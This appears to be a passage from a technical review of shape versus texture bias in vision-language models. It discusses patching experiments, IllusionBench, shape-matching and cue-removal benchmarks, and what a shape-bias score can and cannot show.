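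The team also tried to correct the errors by adding a steering direction to the vectors. In InternVL2, adding it at layer 3 raised accuracy on 293 new images from 83.6% to 87.0%, but adding it at layer 26, where they had located the crossover, raised accuracy by at most 0.3 points. So the layer where a choice becomes readable is not necessarily the best place to change it.

The methods also apply to shape and texture, but the conclusion does not. With a blue banana, "yellow" comes from the language model's knowledge, so some of the conflict has to occur there. With a bottle-textured elephant, both "elephant" and "bottle" come from the image, and the encoder may already represent one more strongly.

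### An experiment that would decide the matter

A search in October 2026 found no study that probed, patched or steered a VLM on cue-conflict images. LLaVA-1.5 7B would be a good starting point, since its encoder stayed frozen in training and neither the encoder nor the connector receives the question. The test should use only images in which the model can recognise both cues, as shown by its answers when the image is shuffled and when noise is added.

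The researcher would put the image first and follow it with either "Identify the primary shape in the image." or the same sentence with "texture". The vectors at the image positions are then identical in every layer, and the two runs differ only in the text. For each image, the score to follow is the margin m, which is the model's score for the shape letter minus its score for the texture letter. The researcher would copy one position's vector from the shape run into the texture run, at one layer at a time:

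effect = (m after patching − m with texture prompt) ÷ (m with shape prompt − m with texture prompt)

If the margin is 3 with the shape prompt, −1 with the texture prompt and 2 after patching, the effect is 3 ÷ 4, or 75%. Copying all text positions together would give 100% at every layer, for the same reason as with the bananas, so the positions have to be tested separately.

Replacing the word "texture" with "shape" before the first layer must have the full effect, because the runs differ in nothing else. After the last layer, only the final position affects the answer, so the effect must move there from the word somewhere in between, perhaps by way of the answer options. In the layers where it moves, the instruction turns into a choice of cue. With 300 suitable images, 32 layers and three groups of positions, the test needs 28,800 short runs in each direction.

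This would explain how a prompt changes the answer, but not why the model prefers shape when the question is neutral. To study that preference, the researcher would keep the neutral question and patch the vectors at the image positions. The new vectors could come from the same elephant photograph with a clock texture instead of a bottle texture. Many such pairs already exist, because each object photograph appears in 7.5 of the conflict images on average.

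If the patch raises the score for "clock" and lowers the score for "bottle" at the final position, texture information reaches the point where the model forms its answer. If this effect appears in the middle layers and then disappears, the language model would be suppressing a cue it had already taken in, as Gavrikov and colleagues propose. If the patch has an effect only with the texture prompt, the language model collects texture information only when prompted for it.

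The scores might also show both cues from the start, with shape slightly ahead throughout. To find out whether this lead comes from the encoder, the researcher could fit a content and style split to CLIP's patch vectors, as Saha and colleagues did for other networks, and gradually strengthen the style part before the vectors reach the connector. If a small increase changed most answers to the neutral prompt from "elephant" to "bottle", the later parts of the model would be responding to the relative strength of the two cues, and the default shape bias would come mainly from the encoder. If the answer stayed "elephant" even after a large increase, while the texture prompt still produced "bottle", the connector or the language model would be adding a shape bias. Strengthening random directions by the same amount would show whether unusual vectors alone could change the answers.

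The results could differ between models, as the crossover depths for the blue banana did. The test would be worth repeating on a model such as Qwen3-VL, whose developers trained all three parts together, and on InstructBLIP, where the question can already affect the connector.

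## Whether a high shape-bias score means that a model sees shape

Shape bias measures only which cue a VLM favours when shape and texture conflict. It does not measure reliance, which is how much accuracy the model would lose on ordinary photographs without one of the cues, or ability, which is whether the model can recognise a shape at all. Finding where a VLM chooses between shape and texture would therefore not show how well it recognises shapes.

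### Shapes formed by the elements of a scene

Hemmat, Davies and colleagues, in *Hidden in Plain Sight* (2024), tested models' ability to recognize shapes using pictures in which the parts of a scene together form a familiar shape, as when the houses of a medieval village might form a cat. The researchers gave an image generator a written description of the scene and a black-and-white silhouette, which controlled the layout. The main set of their benchmark, IllusionBench, has 6,864 images made from 48 silhouettes and eleven scenes. Its sixteen classes resemble those of the conflict images, but the researchers replaced some with classes that have clearer outlines. Two further sets use brand logos and emojis.

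The team tested fourteen VLMs, including GPT-4o and several models from the study by Gavrikov and colleagues, such as LLaVA-1.5 and InstructBLIP. They first checked that the models could name the bare silhouettes, then asked for the shape, the scene or both. Shape recall is the share of images for which the answer includes the correct shape. A model gets full credit even if it also mentions the village, so it does not have to choose between the two cues as it does in a shape-bias test.

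Most models had a shape recall of only 10% to 30%, and nearly all were better at naming the scene than the shape. GPT-4o had the highest shape recall on all three sets. On an older set of restyled images, all fourteen models scored above 30%.

Sixty people identified 95.6% to 97.2% of the shapes, depending on the set. Hemmat and colleagues warn against comparing these figures directly with the models' scores, because the participants first saw instructions and solved examples. But the figures show that people can see the shapes. Solved examples improved the scores of the five VLMs that received them only a little, even when an example contained the same kind of shape in another scene. Unfamiliarity with the task therefore probably explains only a small part of the gap between people and models.

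Some of the difficulty may start in the encoder. CLIP's zero-shot accuracy was very low in all scenes except the museum ones, where the object sometimes appears as a sculpture. The researchers trained a linear probe on CLIP's image vectors from five scenes and tested it on six others, with new silhouettes. The probe was 22.4% accurate, compared with 6.25% for guessing.

*SemVink* (2025) tested VLMs on 112 images with hidden words or objects. Accuracy was between 0% and 5.36%, even with hints or solved examples. Shrinking the images to between 32 and 128 pixels, which removes small details but keeps the coarse layout, raised accuracy to between 91% and 100%. The models could evidently recognise these shapes, but not while the details were present. Since hints did not help, this failure is more than a preference that the user can change by asking.

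Telling a model that an image contains a hidden object can also encourage it to guess. *ControlTrace* (2026) therefore includes a version of the prompt that allows the answer "none", which would be a useful control for any of these tests.

### A high shape bias with low shape recall

Lu, Thorat and colleagues (2025), in *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust and shape-based AI vision*, ran the main IllusionBench set on later VLMs and on ordinary image classifiers:

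| Model | Shape recall |
|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ordinary training | 8.7% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 12.5% |
| ResNet-50, trained on restyled images | 14.3% |
| GPT-4o | 15.2% |
| CLIP ViT-B/32 | 15.5% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 21.2% |
| ResNet-50, "developmental" training | 36.2% |

The last model learned from images that started out blurred, low in contrast and almost colourless, and gradually became clearer, to imitate how human vision develops from birth to age 25. Networks trained this way had a shape bias close to that of people.

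The VLM scores in the table are a poor measure of the ability to see shape. Lu and colleagues write that they explicitly prompted the VLMs to look for the shape, but in the prompt given in their methods section they only ask for one of the 1,000 ImageNet classes. A model that saw both the cat and the village could name only one. So these scores partly measure preference and are not comparable with those of Hemmat and colleagues.

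The two ResNets with special training are more informative. Training on restyled images strongly raises shape bias but added less than 6 points of shape recall, much as Doshi and colleagues found with their own test of shape. The developmental network named the shape in 36.2% of the images and the scene in 20.1%. Applying the shape-bias formula to these figures gives:

36.2 ÷ (36.2 + 20.1) ≈ 64%

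The network failed to name the shape in almost two thirds of the images, but it named the scene even less often. Its shape-bias score therefore looks like a moderate preference for shape, and is about the same as the score of LLaVA-1.5 13B on the conflict images (64.1%).

A VLM that scores 65% on conflict images can fail on abstract shapes for several reasons. If its cue accuracy is 80%, it names the shape in only 52% of the conflict images. Those images are also easier in some ways. Style transfer usually preserves contours, so a trunk or a wheel may be enough to identify the object. In the village scene, the cat has no continuous outline and its ear may consist of three roofs, so the model has to combine parts that each look like something else.

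The competing cue is also stronger, because the village is a coherent scene full of recognisable objects, whereas the texture in a conflict image is often hard to identify. A model that always picks the cue with stronger evidence will answer with the shape if the shape's strength is 3 and the texture's is 2. By the same rule, it will answer with the scene if the shape's strength falls to 1 and the scene's is 4.

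### Matching shapes and textures

IllusionBench requires a model to name what it sees. Eppel, Bismut and Strugatski (2025), in *Shape and Texture Recognition in Large Vision-Language Models*, removed this requirement. They showed a model four panels and asked which of the last three contained the same shape as the first, so guessing would be right a third of the time. The shape's orientation, texture and background could differ between panels. Other versions asked for the same texture on a different shape, or the same material on a different 3D object. Each test had 500 images.

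Most of the 2D shapes have no name. The researchers made them by taking one colour channel of a photograph, splitting it into light and dark at a random threshold, and cutting out a connected region. A second set contains outlines of familiar things, such as people, cars and chairs.

The table gives accuracy for four of the VLMs. The 3D columns use simulated scenes in which everything except the target property changes.

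| | 2D shape, rotated, plain | 2D shape, rotated, textured | 3D shape | 2D texture | 3D material |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok-2 | 96% | 77% | 82% | 82% | 87% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 90% | 63% | 69% | 64% | 62% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 95% | 63% | 79% | 75% | 71% |
| Qwen2-VL 72B | 95% | 61% | 75% | 60% | 59% |
| CLIP vectors | 98% | 40% | 55% | 36% | 42% |
| CLIP vectors, with trained network | 100% | 80% | 80% | 78% | 54% |
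| People | 100% | 100% | 97% | 98% | 93% |

All four VLMs matched plain rotated shapes well, but their scores fell by 19 to 34 points when the shapes and backgrounds had random textures. No VLM in the study reached 80% on this test. The textures only made the shape harder to pick out, whereas the texture in a conflict image points to a wrong answer. A preference for shape would not help here, because the question already asks for the shape.

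The models did better with familiar outlines. With rotation and random textures, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 4 Scout both improved from 63% to 79%, but Qwen2-VL only from 61% to 63%. Every shape in the conflict images belongs to a familiar class, so the shape-bias test doesn't measure how models handle shapes without a name.

Eppel and colleagues suspect that VLMs represent a shape much as they would describe it in words. They asked Gemini 1.5 Pro to describe each panel separately, then had a language model choose a match from the descriptions alone. This method was 68% accurate on the textured shapes, compared with 58% when Gemini answered directly from the image. Gemini may still have had information about the shapes beyond what was in the descriptions, but failed to use it when comparing four panels at once.

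The CLIP results support that possibility. Comparing CLIP's image vectors directly gave 40% accuracy on the textured shapes. The researchers then trained a small network to extract only the shape information from the vectors, and accuracy doubled to 80%. Much of that information was therefore present but mixed with other information. A network trained from scratch on the images reached 100%, so CLIP's vectors still seem to lack some shape information.

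Different prompt wordings changed accuracy by up to 8%, and the team reported the best result for each task, so the VLMs' scores may be slightly inflated.

### Newer models

Neither benchmark seems to have published scores for models released in 2026. The newest models in the matching study are o4-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Llama 4 Scout. On real photographs of 3D objects covered in different materials, o4-mini's accuracy was 90%, compared with 100% for people.

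Recent tests with simpler figures suggest that current models recognise isolated shapes well but have trouble keeping track of many at once. In *Diagnosing the Reference Gap* (2026), Claude Opus 4.7 correctly judged whether a single cropped figure was a given shape, such as a parallelogram, in 95.9% of cases. It counted all the shapes in a scene correctly 96.5% of the time, but when it had to count the shapes of just one class, it was correct in 72.0% of scenes. The tests used plain geometric figures, so they cannot show whether the model would find a cat in a village.

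*Can Vision-Language Models See Squares?* (2026) tested three recent models from different companies on grids of text characters and grids of filled squares. All three scored 34 to 54 points higher with text on F1, a scale from 0 to 100 that penalises both missed and invented items. A model may therefore do well on a visual task by using its ability to read, and a cue-conflict score would not show this. *More Accurate, Less Human* (2026) extends the testing to GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, but it studies how models group separate elements, not whether they recognise objects.

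### Removing one cue at a time

To measure reliance, researchers can damage one cue in an ordinary photograph and see how much accuracy falls. Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, did this with 800 ImageNet photographs from sixteen classes. They shuffled pieces of each image to damage shape, smoothed the image with a filter that largely preserves edges to damage texture, and converted it to greyscale to remove colour. Nine large pieces disrupt the overall shape, while 36 small ones also break up local parts. The score is:

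relative accuracy = accuracy on altered images ÷ accuracy on original images

Twenty people took the same test and chose from written class names. (The participants in the original cue-conflict experiment had clicked on icons that looked like silhouettes, which Burgert and colleagues think may have encouraged shape answers.)

| | 9 shuffled pieces | 36 shuffled pieces | Smoothed texture | Greyscale |
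|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96.5% | 76.3% | 97.9% | 99.9% |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83.2% | 27.6% | 79.5% | 92.4% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94.3% | 61.8% | 86.7% | 94.8% |
| ViT | 93.0% | 63.6% | 92.1% | 97.7% |
| CLIP ViT | 95.9% | 75.8% | 94.9% | 98.4% |

The basic ResNet-50 lost nearly three quarters of its accuracy when images were cut into 36 pieces, but only a fifth when their texture was smoothed. Burgert and colleagues conclude that CNNs depend mainly on local shape. This is compatible with CNNs' preference for texture on conflict images. A network may need the curve of an ear to recognise a cat in a photograph, yet classify a picture by its elephant-skin texture when that texture covers the whole image.

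The comparison is fair only if both changes do similar damage. But by the researchers' own measures, shuffling 36 pieces left about 18% of the shape information, while smoothing left about 52% of the texture information. With nine pieces, the basic ResNet-50 lost slightly less accuracy from shuffling than from smoothing.

Jiang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression*, tried to put both kinds of damage on one scale. They describe each image by a fixed set of hand-designed features and calculate how well these features separate the sixteen classes:

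J = spread between classes ÷ spread within classes

damage = 1 − J(altered images) ÷ J(original images)

If J falls from 2.0 to 1.2, the damage is 0.4. The researchers blurred images to remove texture and warped them to disrupt shape, varying the strength of each change. They compared how much accuracy each network kept at similar levels of damage. All five CNNs kept less accuracy after blurring than after warping, which suggests that they rely more on texture than on shape, the reverse of the earlier conclusion.

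However, Jiang and colleagues also replaced both of the main alterations. At one pair of settings that they had not matched for damage, four of the five CNNs already lost more accuracy from blurring than from warping. The reversal may therefore come partly from the new alterations, not only from the matching. Blurring also weakens edges, so some of the accuracy loss attributed to texture may come from weakened shape cues. The two studies do not settle which cue these CNNs rely on more.

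Neither study tested a VLM that answers in text, though both tested a vision transformer trained with CLIP's method, using it as an image classifier. This network came closest to people in the first study. In the second, it kept 85.2% of its accuracy after blurring and 85.9% after warping, at the same unmatched settings. This is some evidence that CLIP-type encoders don't depend heavily on either cue alone, but a language model could still use their output differently. The method would be easy to apply to VLMs, since it needs only altered photographs and the usual multiple-choice question.

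The cues a network relies on also depend on what it has learned to classify. Burgert and colleagues trained ResNet-50s on other kinds of images and found that texture mattered more for satellite and aerial photographs, while colour mattered more for many medical images. A preference measured with pictures of cats and bottles may not carry over to such tasks.

### Shape and colour in new categories

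Preference itself can also vary with the task. *The In-Context Inductive Biases of Vision-Language Models Differ Across Modalities* (Allen, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2025) tested how GPT-4o, a Claude model and a Gemini model extend a new category from a few examples, given as photographs of simple toy objects or as written descriptions of them. In one task, a green cube was a "dax" and a yellow sphere a "fep", and the model had to say which a yellow cube was. Answering "dax" meant following shape, and "fep" meant following colour. In another task, the model saw several objects with the same made-up name and had to decide whether the name also applied to objects that matched only in shape or only in colour.

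The models generally favoured shape, and in both naming tasks they did so more strongly with photographs than with text. In a third task, the models had to pick the odd one out from a set where one object had a different colour and another a different shape. Gemini's shape bias was again stronger with photographs, but GPT-4o's and Claude's were stronger with text. Only Claude's reversal was statistically significant.

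Word order also mattered in written descriptions. Models followed shape more often after "an object that has shape cube and color red" than after the same description with the colour first. Allen and colleagues suggest that the models treat the property mentioned first as more important, as people sometimes do.

This experiment gives independent evidence that VLMs tend to favour shape, and it avoids the flaws of style transfer. But the alternative was colour, not texture, and a model that groups objects by shape rather than colour may not do so when the alternative is texture. Cubes and spheres are also easy to tell apart, so the experiment shows which property the models use when both are obvious, but not how well they recognise difficult shapes.

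### What a shape-bias figure can support

InternVL-Chat 1.1's shape bias of 68.3% means that the model named the shape about twice as often as the texture when asked the neutral question about these 1,200 images. Researchers can compare this score with the encoder's, or with the model's score under another prompt.

A shape-bias score of 68.3% does not mean that the model recognises 68.3% of shapes. The model could do much worse on unfamiliar outlines or shapes hidden in scenes than on the conflict images, and it might also do poorly on photographs that have lost their texture.

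A higher score is also weak evidence that a model sees more like people do, as the ResNet-50 trained on restyled images shows. To claim that a VLM has human-like shape recognition, researchers would need to test it on the conflict images, plain silhouettes and abstract shapes in scenes, and test people with the same instructions and examples. Testing the scenes both at full size and shrunk would show whether a failure comes from the shape itself or from the surrounding detail.
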